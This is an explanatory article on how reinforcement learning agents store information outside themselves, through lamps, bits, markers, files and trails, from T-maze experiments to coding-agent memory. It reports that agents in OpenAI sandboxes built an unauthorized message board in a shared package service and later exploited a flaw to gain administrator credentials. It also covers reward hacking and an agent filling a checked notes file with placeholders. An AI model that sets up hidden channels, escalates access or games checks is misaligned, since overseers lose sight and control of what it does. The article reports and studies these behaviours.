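# When reinforcement learners repurpose environment channels as memory or communication

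## How an agent can store information outside itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent acts on an environment, which can be a grid of squares in a toy simulation or, for the language models of 2026, a working computer with files, a command line and links to other machines. Some of the changes an agent makes to its environment last, so it can leave information there that it or other agents can find later. Designers sometimes provide a place for this, but agents have also used parts of the environment meant for other purposes. In its August 2026 technical report on how its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI describes agents that passed notes to one another through a service meant to supply them with software packages.

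### Choosing an action from what is in view

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, describe the basic loop in a form that suits this subject, because it refers only to what the agent observes and does. At each step *t* the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment then returns a reward *r*ₜ₊₁ and a new observation. Training pushes the agent towards actions that raise the sum

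*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes distant rewards count for less. One attempt at a task is an episode. When it ends, the environment should return to its starting condition, and anything that escapes the reset can carry information into the next attempt.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy may use the whole history of observations and actions, but a memoryless policy uses only the current observation. This is enough in noughts and crosses, where the agent can see the whole board and the order of earlier moves is irrelevant. A robot in a building with identical corridors may need more, because its camera image does not reveal which floor it is on. The robot faces partial observability, meaning that the current observation does not contain everything it needs to choose well.

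*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) starts from the premise that acting under partial observability requires memory. The paper is about memory inside the agent, but its premise does not require the memory to be there.

### One bit in a T-shaped maze

The usual small example is the T-maze, a test that machine learning borrowed from neuroscience. Bakker's 2001 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* describes a version for reinforcement learners. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" visible only from that spot shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the far end. Bakker coded the observations as three digits, using 011 or 110 at the start, 101 throughout the corridor and 010 at the junction, so the junction looks the same whatever the sign showed. A correct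 turn earns a reward of 4 and a wrong one −0.1. Either turn ends the episode, and the goal's location is chosen at random again for the next.

A memoryless policy has to treat every arrival at the junction alike, so it can only turn north with some fixed probability *p*. The goal lies north half the time, so the chance of a correct turn is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever *p* is. The average payoff at the junction is 1.95, against 4 for an agent that knows the way. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same ratio for a version that pays 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for a wrong turn: the best memoryless policy averages 0.5 and the best policy with memory 1.0. The whole gap comes from one bit of information, whether the goal lies north, which the agent had at the entrance and lacks at the junction.

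In most research, the agent stores that bit internally. The simplest method is to keep a window of recent observations, but the window has to stretch back to the entrance. Eberhard and colleagues explain that the complexity of learning from windows grows exponentially with their length. Neural networks with internal memory do better. Bakker's LSTM, one such network, learned the maze in all ten runs at every corridor length he tried up to 50 steps. By 2023, Ni and colleagues had trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to remember the bit for 1,500 steps.

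Bakker also gave a simple table-based learner one extra bit, which it could switch on and off by its actions and which appeared in its observations. The task required only one bit of memory, but this learner did worst of the three systems he compared. He thought this was probably because its learning rule did not compute how earlier events had affected later performance. Being able to store information externally therefore does not guarantee that an agent will learn to do so usefully.

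An agent can also go back to a cue and look again. In a variant of the maze in *More Than Irrational* (2025), the agent first had to walk to the spot where the cue was. An agent with no memory learned to skip the trip and guess. One with a 70% chance of losing its memory learned to return to the cue and recheck it. That works while the cue is still there and the walk is short, but the agent would have to change something in the maze to store information there.

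### Write, persist, read back

In a modified version of Bakker's maze, a lamp hangs over the junction and its switch is at the entrance. The agent can see from both places whether the lamp is on, and every episode starts with it off. The memoryless policy below makes the correct turn every time.

| Current observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Sign for north, lamp off | Press the switch |
| Sign for north, lamp on | Walk down the corridor |
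| Sign for south, lamp off | Walk down the corridor |
| Corridor | Keep walking |
| Junction, lamp on | Turn north |
| Junction, lamp off | Turn south |

The agent still remembers nothing itself, but it has arranged for its later observation to contain the missing bit of information. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give everyday examples, such as a grocery list, a string round a finger, and a book left by the door so that its owner will take it to work. Each changes what a person will later perceive "in such a way that a memoryless policy will perform well".

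The lamp is a channel because an action can write to it, what was written lasts for some time, and an agent can observe it later, which is called the read-back. The agent cannot write if the wire to the switch is cut, the bit does not persist if a timer turns the lamp off too soon, and there is no read-back if a screen blocks the lamp. With any one of these faults, the agent is again right only half the time. Partial faults do less harm. If something sets the lamp at random in a fraction *q* of episodes, the agent turns correctly in 1 − *q*/2 of them, which is 90% when *q* is 0.2. An unreliable channel can still be worth using, depending on how much reward the agent gives up to write to it.

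Martin and colleagues define a stricter notion, the "artifact", as an observation that guarantees that some particular different observation came earlier. Their example is a folded page corner, which tells whoever finds it that the page was once unfolded. In the maze, a lit lamp at the junction guarantees that the sign pointed north. They prove that a history *H* containing an artifact can be shortened by one observation, to *H*′, without losing information about the next observation. They write this as I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*′), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

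The guarantee is strict enough to exclude a lamp that something occasionally sets at random, even though an agent that relies on the lamp can still be right nine times in ten. In one respect, the definition of an artifact is broader than that of a channel, because it includes marks that the agent had no part in making, such as a path that a designer painted on the floor.

Storing information externally does not take much intelligence. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without a brain, leaves slime wherever it crawls and avoids slime when it forages. *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) reports that 39 of 40 moulds chose a clean path over a slimed one when both led to identical food. In a second test, with sugar behind a U-shaped barrier, 96% of the moulds got round the barrier within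 120 hours on a clean surface, but only 33% did on a surface already coated with slime. The moulds on the coated surface still laid trails, but they could no longer use them to tell where they had been, because the trails did not stand out from the background. A control without the barrier showed no sign that the coating slowed the moulds or kept them from detecting the sugar.

A trace is a lasting change that behaviour produces, whether or not it was meant to inform. A slime trail is one example. Stigmergy is coordination through traces in a shared environment, and ants are the familiar example. Reid and colleagues point out that an ant's scent trail spares the ant from remembering the route to food and also shows its nestmates the way.

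### When someone else reads it

A change an agent makes to its environment serves as external memory when the same agent uses it later, and as communication when a different agent does. The ants' trail can serve both purposes, and so can the lamp in the maze. Suppose one agent sees the sign and presses the switch, and a second agent, which never saw the sign, starts halfway down the corridor and uses the lamp to turn correctly. The switch and lamp work as before, but the lamp is now a means of communication, even if the first agent doesn't know that the second exists.

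OpenAI found this shift from memory to communication while training its own models. Each run took place in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to isolate it from other runs and outside systems, but many runs shared some infrastructure. Agents first wrote notes there, often as external memory and sometimes just to test the system. Other agents found the notes, and some inferred that they were not alone and could use the same place to collaborate. OpenAI's account of the agents' purposes comes from a later review of their written reasoning, which is weaker evidence of why they acted than of what they wrote. For a designer, the order of events matters more than the motives, because private notes that persist in a shared place need only a second reader to become a message system.

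### What "off limits" can mean

The designer of the maze put the lamp there for light. If an agent uses it to carry the sign's message, the lamp becomes a repurposed channel, meaning one that carries information although its designer provided it for something else. Calling such a channel "off limits" can mean at least three things, which support very different conclusions about the agent.

Repurposing a channel may mean only using it in a way nobody intended. OpenAI's package service, Artifactory, was there to deliver software, and the agents held shared credentials for that purpose. They used those credentials to build a message board, "without exploiting a vulnerability", as OpenAI puts it. Similarly, the lamp in the maze is an ordinary lamp with an ordinary switch.

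An agent's instructions may forbid it to use part of its environment, for example with the line "leave the switch alone". *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts that differ only in what they permit. One asks the model to exploit flaws in its training tasks whenever it can, another tells it to solve problems normally, and a third adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do otherwise. Such wording changes what an agent is permitted to do but not what it is able to do. The older experiments have no equivalent, because a table-based learner in a gridworld doesn't read instructions, and its designer can forbid an action only by attaching a penalty to it.

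Or it may mean that a technical barrier stood in the way. In late June 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke through such a barrier by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory that turned their ordinary credentials into an administrator's. The notes from the month before had required only access that the agents already had.

These three conditions vary independently. A switch can be forbidden but unlocked, or locked but not mentioned in the instructions. OpenAI's phrase for the agents' messages, "unauthorized communication", would fit any of the three. Most of the evidence on repurposed channels concerns uses that designers did not intend but had neither forbidden nor blocked. It shows that agents find and use channels, but it shows much less about whether they would break a rule to do so.

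Reward hacking is getting reward in a way the task's designer did not intend, a definition close to the one in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Tampering is changing the process that computes, feeds or records the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering from "gaming" a reward function that stays intact.

Whether the agent with the lamp is reward hacking depends on what the maze is for. If the designer wants an agent that reaches the goal, the lamp is a good solution. But researchers mostly use the T-maze to test memory, and *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) calls it a "classic memory testing environment". For someone who wants to know how long a network can hold a bit, an agent that gets a perfect score by pressing a switch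 has hacked the reward. It has not tampered with anything, since a correct turn still earns 4 and a wrong one −0.1. The absence of tampering would be harder to establish if the agent had stored its bit in the file where the maze records the score.

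## Agents given bits, markers or files to write on

In some experiments, designers have deliberately given agents somewhere to store information, so the agents break no rule by using it. These experiments are the best evidence of how well agents can learn to use such storage. For about twenty years the results were modest, and agents that could write to a bit did not reliably learn to use it outside very small problems. Coding agents in 2026 do much better with files, apparently because they already know how to use them when reinforcement learning starts.

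### A cart with one bit

According to *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the idea goes back to Michael Littman, who in 1993 discussed a hypothetical agent that controls a few bits of external memory. In 1999 Peshkin and colleagues tried it with two learning algorithms on five small problems. In the four that required memory, they gave the agent one extra bit to observe and two extra actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it.

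In the main test, a cart had to drive along a line of five locations from the unloading point to the loading point, then back for a reward. The cart could not see whether it was loaded, so each middle location looked the same in both directions. The cart can solve this with one bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. It drives right while the bit is set and left while it is clear.

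With this design, every write takes a time step. An agent could instead move and write at once if each ordinary action were paired with a new setting of the memory. But each bit would then double the number of actions, so an agent with four moves and six bits would have 4 × 2⁶ = 256 actions. Peshkin and colleagues used separate write actions to keep the number down. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021), which used their method as a baseline, switched to paired actions to avoid the wasted steps.

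One of the two algorithms was SARSA(λ), which keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*x*, *a*) of the reward that will follow action *a* after observation *x*. In its simplest form, with λ = 0, it updates the table after every step:

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*x*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*x*, *a*)]

Here α is the size of the correction, and *x*′ and *a*′ are the next observation and action. The rule relies on the estimate for *x*′, which is misleading when one observation can stand for several situations. With λ = 1, the algorithm waits until the trial ends and adjusts each choice using the reward that actually followed, and this setting worked best.

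The other algorithm, VAPS, came from Leemon Baird and Andrew Moore. The version that worked best here adjusts an action's entry in proportion to *N* − E[*N*], where *N* is the number of times the agent took the action in a trial and E[*N*] is the number expected under its policy. Unusual choices therefore get more of the credit or blame.

Both algorithms easily handled the three simplest problems, one of which needed no memory. They did about equally well on the five-location cart problem, over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. Most runs settled on the shortest possible trial of nine steps, presumably eight moves and one change to the bit. A few reached nine steps and then got worse.

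When Peshkin and colleagues added a second loading point and a punishment for loading there, VAPS still came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. Even with a good policy, a cart would sometimes pick up the wrong load while exploring. SARSA then penalized every choice on the route equally, whereas VAPS mostly penalized the unusual choice that had caused the mistake.

### Writing and reading have to develop together

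A bit is useless until the agent acts differently depending on its value. Acting differently is equally useless until the value has something to do with the past. The lamp in the T-maze shows how these two requirements interact. Suppose the agent turns the lamp on with probability *a* when the sign points north and *b* when it points south. At the junction, it turns north with probability *c* if the lamp is on and *d* if it is off. Its chance of a correct turn is then

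½ + ½(*a* − *b*)(*c* − *d*)

The difference *a* − *b* measures how much the agent's writing depends on the sign, and *c* − *d* measures how much its turning depends on the lamp. If both are zero, changing only one leaves the chance of a correct turn at one half. An untrained agent will usually have some accidental preferences, but if both differences are 0.1, it turns correctly 50.5% of the time, which is hard to tell from luck. Perfect writing would raise that only to 55% if *c* − *d* stayed at 0.1. Learning is slow at first and speeds up because improvement in each skill increases the benefit of improving the other.

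A penalty for pressing the switch makes it harder for the agent to start learning to use it. Suppose each press subtracts *k* units of reward and the agent never presses the switch when the sign points south. With Bakker's payoffs of 4 and −0.1, pressing it for north is worthwhile only if *c* − *d* is greater than *k*/4.1. Below that level, training discourages pressing, and an agent that never presses the switch gains nothing by learning to look at the lamp.

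Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a learner can get permanently stuck with a suboptimal policy. In their example, the agent makes two moves per episode, choosing from actions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and always sees the same thing. The best sequence is 0 then 2, which earns 1. After any other first move, action 2 earns −0.5 or −5. At the start of training, the agent moves at random and its bits are unrelated to its first move, so choosing 2 as the second move earns −2.375 on average, while choosing 3 earns 0.5625. The agent therefore learns to choose 3 as its second move. The best first move before a 3 is 1, so it settles on 1 then 3, which earns 0.75.

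Two bits are enough to represent the best policy, because the agent could record whether its first move was 0 and then choose 2 only if it was. But the agent never learns this policy, however many bits it has and even if it knows the exact value of every action under its current policy. The proof covers one learning rule that starts from random behaviour and breaks ties in a fixed way, so other algorithms may learn the best policy.

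One possible remedy is to encourage useful writing before it earns reward in the task. *Learning What to Memorize* tries to do this with intrinsic motivation, a reward from the learning system rather than the task.

### Memories that hold only what happened

Another weakness of bits is that an agent can write something false. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this with a small room that contains a cookie and a button. Until the agent presses the button, a force pulls it down, and nine out of ten attempts to move up fail. The agent cannot see whether the force is on, but it could set a bit to record that it has pressed the button. It could also set the bit without pressing the button. The learner associates a set bit with an easy walk to the cookie, so this appears to improve the agent's prospects even though the force is still on.

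A second example shows how the error gets into the estimates. The agent must perform three actions in the order 1, 2, 3 to earn a reward of 1, and its memory shows the last action it saved. Once it has learned the right sequence, a memory that shows "2" means the reward is one action away. Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, values starting with action 2 at γ because that action leads directly to this memory. It values the correct start, action 1, at γ² because the reward is one step further away. Since γ is greater than γ², the agent switches to starting with 2 and earns nothing. In the experiment, Q-learning kept jumping between the perfect policy and one that earned zero.

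The remedy in *The Act of Remembering* is to restrict what the agent can write. Its O*k* memory holds up to *k* past observations, and at each step the agent chooses only whether to save the current one, which pushes out the oldest. A variant, OA*k*, saves the action too. The agent can fail to save something important, but it cannot record an event that never happened. It also has only two memory choices per step, compared with 64 if it could write six bits. Similarly, a trail that an agent leaves by moving marks only places where the agent has been.

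Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these memories with bits and with LSTM networks, training each combination 30 times with PPO, a standard algorithm. In two tasks with rooms joined by a long hallway, agents with six-slot memories succeeded, while the LSTM agents did no better than chance. In two gridworlds with a narrow field of view, agents with three-slot memories found good policies in every run, but about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones. The results on Atari games were mixed. The O3 memory beat the LSTM at Seaquest, but OA3 did badly with PPO. Training with O*k* was 1.06 to 9.85 times faster on ordinary processors.

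The comparison with bits is not quite even, because a slot that holds a whole observation carries far more than one bit. This difference in capacity cannot explain why agents failed to use a bit consistently in the room with the button, where the task needs only one. Agents did far better there with an algorithm that counted 20 steps of actual reward before relying on an estimate than with one that counted five.

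### Markers dropped by evolved networks

The abilities to write and read can also evolve together. In *Emergence of Memory in Reactive Agents Equipped With Environmental Markers*, Chung and Choe (2011) evolved simple neural networks that could drop markers in their surroundings and detect them later. These networks had no internal memory, but they performed about as well as networks with internal memory at catching falling balls and foraging for food.

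*Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route* (Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues, 2024) compares how easily different kinds of memory evolve. The agent has to catch two balls that fall at different speeds. By the time it reaches the fast ball, the slow one is out of sensor range, so the agent needs some way to find its way back. The alternatives to external markers were time-delay networks, which receive earlier sensor readings as well as current ones, and recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Each of the 150 runs per design began with 200 networks and lasted up to 100 generations.

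| Network | Runs that produced a successful agent | Average generation of first success |
|---|---|---|
| Marker-dropping | 100% | 11.5 |
| Time-delay, 5 to 20 delays | 61–77% | 47–53 |
| Recurrent | 36% | 58.7 |

The marker-dropping agents also coped better when the balls fell at new speeds. In preliminary runs that allowed both markers and internal loops, the successful networks relied heavily on markers and had at most one loop.

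These experiments use evolution rather than reinforcement learning, and no agent learns during its life. The algorithm scores complete networks, keeps the better ones and varies them, so a network that happens to drop a marker and steer by it is scored on both behaviours together. A reinforcement learner has to work out which of its separate choices led to the reward. *The origin of epistemic structures* is closer to reinforcement learning. It simulates organisms that only react to their surroundings but learn within their lifetimes to add useful structures to their world.

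The starting networks also gave the marker-droppers an advantage. Mahato and colleagues connected every sensor to every output, so the marker-droppers began with a link from their marker sensors to their movements, while the recurrent networks still had to grow their loops and the time-delay networks had to activate their delayed inputs. They argue that this advantage is realistic, since an animal already excretes and has senses. They expect markers to work mainly in spatial tasks, where a marker can sit at the place it concerns. They also note that the agents could not tell their own markers from another agent's.

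### Files that coding agents keep

An agent can write anything in a file, true or false, so a file is more like a bit than like an O*k* memory. Work on bits would suggest that learning to use files is very hard, but a language model has seen a lot of computer code before reinforcement learning begins and already has some idea of why one would save a file and open it again.

Luo, Mao and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could build on this in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on four kinds of long task: a series of six related purchases, software repair, research questions, and building machine-learning models. The agent can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context. When the context fills up or a purchase is complete, the environment prompts the agent to write up to 8,192 bytes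 in a file named CONTINUATION.md. It checks that the file has changed and isn't empty, then erases the conversation so far. The agent gets the file's location but not its contents, so it has to open the file to find out what it was doing.

Luo and colleagues count only files in one folder, .agent_memory, as memory. The agent may keep notes there besides the compulsory file. Program code, temporary files and caches elsewhere do not count, even if the agent consults them later. Each agent works in a private workspace that the system deletes at the end of the episode, so a later agent cannot find its session files.

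The reward is almost entirely for the task. The agent earns 1 for a software repair that passes hidden tests, and a share of 1 for each correct purchase. It earns nothing for good notes, but loses 0.1 in software repair and 0.02 in research questions for a failed compulsory write. The table compares the trained model's results with those of the same model before training and of a version trained on the same rewards but with six special-purpose memory tools instead of files.

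| Success rate on test tasks | Before training | Trained with memory tools | Trained with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 11.6% | 16.7% | 97.1% |
| Software repair | 10.9% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Research questions | 36.7% | 28.1% | 55.5% |
| Machine learning | 10.2% | 29.7% | 38.3% |
| Average | 17.4% | 25.3% | 54.4% |

Some of the 37-point rise must come from the agent getting better at the tasks. To isolate the effect of the notes, Luo and colleagues blanked the agent's memory files just after its conversation was first erased. Success fell by 14.1 points on average, and by 29.4 in the purchasing tasks. Replacing the notes with equally long notes from another task lowered success by 11.5 points on average. The agents were therefore using what they had written. The strongest competing method, which trains an agent to summarise its own context, averaged 48.0%.

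The agents also took more notes than the environment required. The share of episodes in which they saved something beyond the compulsory file, retrieved it and used it rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. The agents with special-purpose tools tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 responses, mostly with malformed commands. They never completed the sequence of saving, retrieving and using, so training could not reinforce it. A fuller training method that also rewarded tool use raised the share of episodes with the full sequence to 14.1%, so a model can learn to use an unfamiliar form of memory, but it needs more help.

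When Luo and colleagues tested the trained agent with only the compulsory file as memory, it kept trying to write other files, and its success in the purchasing tasks fell to zero. An agent trained under that restriction from the start learned to put everything into the one file and averaged 41.8% across the four kinds of task.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in November, suggests that the size of the September gain depended a good deal on the set-up. Luo, Mao and colleagues changed the mix of tasks, the rewards and the tool format, and ran half as many training episodes. The untrained model now averaged 45.3%, and training it with files and task rewards raised this only to 54.2%. That training made the model worse at the machine-learning tasks. Replacing the task reward with detailed scores from a larger model, which judged each piece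 of text the agent wrote, brought the average to 64.6%. A competing method that used an unfamiliar procedure for rewriting memory scored zero on everything until the model had examples to imitate.

An agent may have little need for a designated place for notes, as one September episode shows. In a machine-learning task, the agent passed the check on its compulsory notes file by filling it with placeholders from the template. After the environment erased the conversation, the agent found nothing useful in the file, so it looked through its workspace and opened train.py, the program it had been working on. Train.py was outside the memory folder and did not count as memory, but the agent saw from the code that it had been using the same half of the data for training and validation. It fixed the mistake and submitted a valid result.

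## Agents that use trails and their own position as memory

The September agent reopened a training program that showed it what it had been doing, although the program was not meant as a note. Much simpler agents can get similar help even when their designer gives them no bit, marker or file to write on. An agent may leave a trail as it moves, and even without a trail, its position can depend on what it saw earlier. The evidence that agents use their own position as memory is strong, because researchers have moved robots to a different spot and watched them head for the wrong goal. The evidence about trails is weaker, because most of it comes from paths that the designers drew.

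### What a folded page guarantees

In Martin and colleagues' folded-page example, a reader called Alice sees one of three things at each step: a folded page (A), an unfolded page (B) or something unrelated (C). A is an artifact of B.

Suppose her history *H* is C, B, C, C, A. The theorem that she can drop one observation at no cost rests on a standard rule for splitting information into parts. If *X* is the dropped observation and *H*′ is what remains, then

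I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*′) + I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *X* | *H*′)

The last term is the information *X* adds for someone who already has *H*′. Here *H*′ is C, ?, C, C, A. The A at the end shows that the gap was B, so the term is zero. If a history contains several artifacts of different observations, Alice can drop one observation for each, but two artifacts of the same observation let her drop only one.

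The proof assumes slightly more than the definition provides, because it treats the time of the earlier observation as known. A folded page shows that Alice once saw it unfolded, but not when. If her shortened history were B, ?, C, C, A, the first B would already explain the fold, so the missing observation need not have been B. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Martin and colleagues tightened the definition by adding a condition on the steps between the two observations.

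The theorem concerns a record of past observations, but the agents in the experiments keep no such record. They choose each action from the current observation, using learned numerical weights. Martin and colleagues therefore measure memory by the number of weights an agent needs. Memory in this sense includes everything the agent has learned about the task, such as which way to go from each square. The bit in the T-maze is different because it changes from one episode to the next, so earlier training cannot supply it.

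### Comparing agents of different sizes

If a visible path does some of an agent's remembering, a small agent with the path should be able to match a larger one without it. Let *P*(*C*) be the reward that an agent with capacity *C* earns when the path is visible, and *P*₀(*C*) the reward it earns when there is no path. Martin and colleagues define an agent as externalizing memory if

*P*₀(*C*′) < *P*(*C*) for every *C*′ ≤ *C*

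In the experiments, however, they test whether

*P*(*C*) ≥ *P*₀(*C*′) for some *C*′ > *C*

The definition compares the agent with others of the same size or smaller, while the test compares it with a larger one. Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a path raises a 64-weight agent's score from 10 to 11, and that without a path, smaller agents score less than 10 and a 256-weight agent scores 50. The 64-weight agent meets the definition, but the path has replaced little capacity. Martin and colleagues also give *C*′ − *C* as an upper limit on the amount of externalized memory, which makes sense only if *C*′ is larger than *C*, as in the test.

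An agent can pass the test merely because the larger agent happened to do poorly. In the May slides, Martin and colleagues assume that reward always rises with capacity, which would rule this out. They also propose "a better definition" that combines the two conditions. In the experiments, reward did not always rise with capacity, which limits what we can conclude from some of the results.

### Paths on a 13 × 13 grid

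The agent has to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, then returns to the start for another episode. Each square has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent sees the 3 × 3 block of squares centred on its position. It gets no reward for following a path.

Martin and colleagues compared a grid with no path to grids that showed the shortest path, a path eight steps longer, a misleading path that headed for the goal and then veered off, or a random path. They also tested a grid that had landmarks, such as circles and triangles, instead of a path, and one where the agent left its own fading trail. They ran each combination 30 times from different random starting weights.

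The experiments used two kinds of learner. Linear Q-learning estimates the value of an action by multiplying each visible pixel by a weight and adding up the results. DQN estimates it with a neural network, which here had two or three layers of 4 to 32 units each. The table gives the average number of times the linear agents reached the goal, which is their total reward.

| Weights per action | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
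|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Longer path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

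The shortest path gave the clearest result. An agent with this path and 16 weights per action reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path, and did about as well as a pathless agent with 400 weights. Martin and colleagues conclude from the comparison with 64 weights that the agent with the path externalized at most 48 weights per action. A linear agent would need 169 weights, far more than 16, to give every square an independent value.

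The gains for DQN were smaller. For example, a three-layer network with 16 units per layer earned an average reward of 4,313 with the shortest path, while one with 32 units per layer earned 4,179 without it. The standard errors were 60 and 133, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The shortest path raised the average reward in every comparison between networks of the same size.

### Why a visible path helps

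These results show that a visible path can make up for an agent's smaller size, but not that the agent uses the path as memory, because the path may help simply by making the picture easier to interpret. A 16-weight agent on the shortest path needs to learn only how to move when certain pixels beneath it are dark. Martin and colleagues give much the same explanation, noting that combinations of a few horizontal and vertical pixels are enough to pick a good action.

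They argue that the agents did more than follow paths, since random paths and landmarks also helped. The table supports this. At 576 weights, the misleading path was as useful as the shortest one, so the agents must have learned where to leave it. But this result also fits the simpler explanation that any large, distinctive shape helps an agent tell one square from another, even if the shape has nothing to do with the agent's past.

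The comparison between linear agents is harder to interpret because those with more weights have a wider view as well as more memory. An agent with 16 weights sees only the central 4 × 4 pixels, whereas one with 576 sees all 24 × 24. The path may therefore partly make up for a narrower view rather than for less memory. The DQN agents all had the full view, which makes them a cleaner test, and they benefited less from the path.

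The grid without a path also differs from the theory's control, an "artifactless copy" that keeps the same observations but adds enough randomness that none of them guarantees anything about the past. Martin and colleagues only removed the visible path. The pathless grid still has artifacts by their original definition, because every episode begins on the same square, so an agent that recognizes any other square can be certain that it saw the starting square earlier. The experiments therefore compare grids with and without a visual aid, and the theorem does not predict which agents should do better.

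The agent can read a fixed path but cannot alter it. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that reading may be more fundamental than writing when an agent learns to navigate. However, a fixed path contains only what the designer put there, so an agent that uses it has not stored anything.

### A trail the agent makes itself

The fading trail comes closer to external memory. Whenever the agent moves, the environment darkens eight pixels along the line from its old square to its new one. It also picks 300 map pixels at random and clears them with a probability of one in four. The map has 104 × 104 pixels, so a mark lasts about 144 steps on average. Crossing the grid from corner to corner takes 24 moves, so a mark can outlast several trips. In the May slides, Martin and colleagues describe a path that settles where the agent goes most often and becomes optimal over time, which suggests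 the trail survives from one episode to the next.

The agent leaves a trail as it moves and has no separate action for making marks. The trail shows where it has been but not which way it was heading. By contrast, the simulated foragers in *Reactive Agents Learn to Add Epistemic Structures to the World* (Chandrasekharan and Stewart, 2004) learned to stop and mark the ground, and then made trips in half the time.

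Agents with the trail earned more on average at every size, but the gains were much smaller than those from the shortest path. Martin and colleagues tested only linear agents because DQN learns from stored experiences, which does not work when the scene keeps changing. They found significant evidence of externalized memory only at 256 weights. The agent of that size with a trail earned 7,599, while the 400-weight agent without one earned 6,434.

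That comparison favors the trail-maker partly because the pathless agent with 400 weights did worse than the one with 256, which earned 6,842. Against the pathless agent of its own size, the trail-maker's lead is about 1.4 times its standard error, which is not significant at the 5% level that Martin and colleagues used. Against the largest pathless agent, it has no lead. The landmarks pass the test at 256 weights partly because of the same low score. Martin and colleagues also report weaker evidence for the trail at 400 weights, but the only larger agent without a trail earned more, 7,784 against 7,639. In the May slides, they say that the trail results satisfy the definition "approximately".

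A self-made trail probably helps somewhat, though it is unclear whether it does so by recording the agent's past. A direct test would replace the trail halfway through a run with one leading somewhere else and check whether the agent goes there. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) proposes tests of this kind for robots with internal memory. It warns against concluding that a robot uses its memory just because adding memory improves its score. In its example, a robot picks up a block from one of two trays and later has to put it back in the right one. The tester gives the robot one of two histories that end in the same scene and checks whether changing the memory changes the action. An equivalent test exists for robots that store information in their position.

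### The road sign problem

The road sign problem is a version of the T-maze for robots that move continuously instead of from square to square. The cue is a light on the left or right of the corridor, and the robot must turn to that side at the junction, where it can no longer see the light.

In *Evolving Internal Memory for T-Maze Tasks in Noisy Environments*, Kim tested this with a simulated robot and controllers with a limited number of internal states. He made the robot drive straight until it reached the junction. Controllers with one state, which have no memory, then turned the correct way half the time, while two states were enough for a perfect score. One successful controller turned right by default and changed state if it passed a light on the left.

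Kim points out that the task needs no memory if the robot can steer freely in the corridor. When the robot sees a light on the left, it can move to the left wall and follow that wall round the corner. Otherwise, it can follow the right wall. At the junction, it need not remember the light because it is already beside the correct wall. Its position stores whether it saw a light on the left, and its distance sensors detect which wall it is near.

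In 2002, Ziemke and Thieme found such a solution while studying something else. Their paper, *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, was about networks that could change their own connections as a form of short-term memory. In the simplest maze, the successful network they describe never changed its connections. It followed the left wall when the light was on the left, and otherwise turned right at the wall on the far side of the junction.

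In a harder maze, the robot passed two lights before two junctions, and each light showed which way to turn at one of them. The network stored part of this information internally, in its connections, and part in the robot's position and heading. When the robot passed a light on the left, the network changed its connections in a way that made the robot drift diagonally across the corridor. It made the same change whether this was the first light or the second. But the robot met the wall at the first junction at an angle that depended on where the drift had begun, and that angle determined which way it turned.

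### Moving the robot to change its memory

In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) studied a similar double maze in more detail. Two green signs in the first corridor, each on the left or right, directed a simulated robot to one of four destinations. Carvalho and Nolfi varied the length of the corridors and the robot's starting position and direction so that it could not rely on a fixed sequence of movements. They evolved three kinds of network, repeating each experiment ten times, and then gave the best robots 600 trials.

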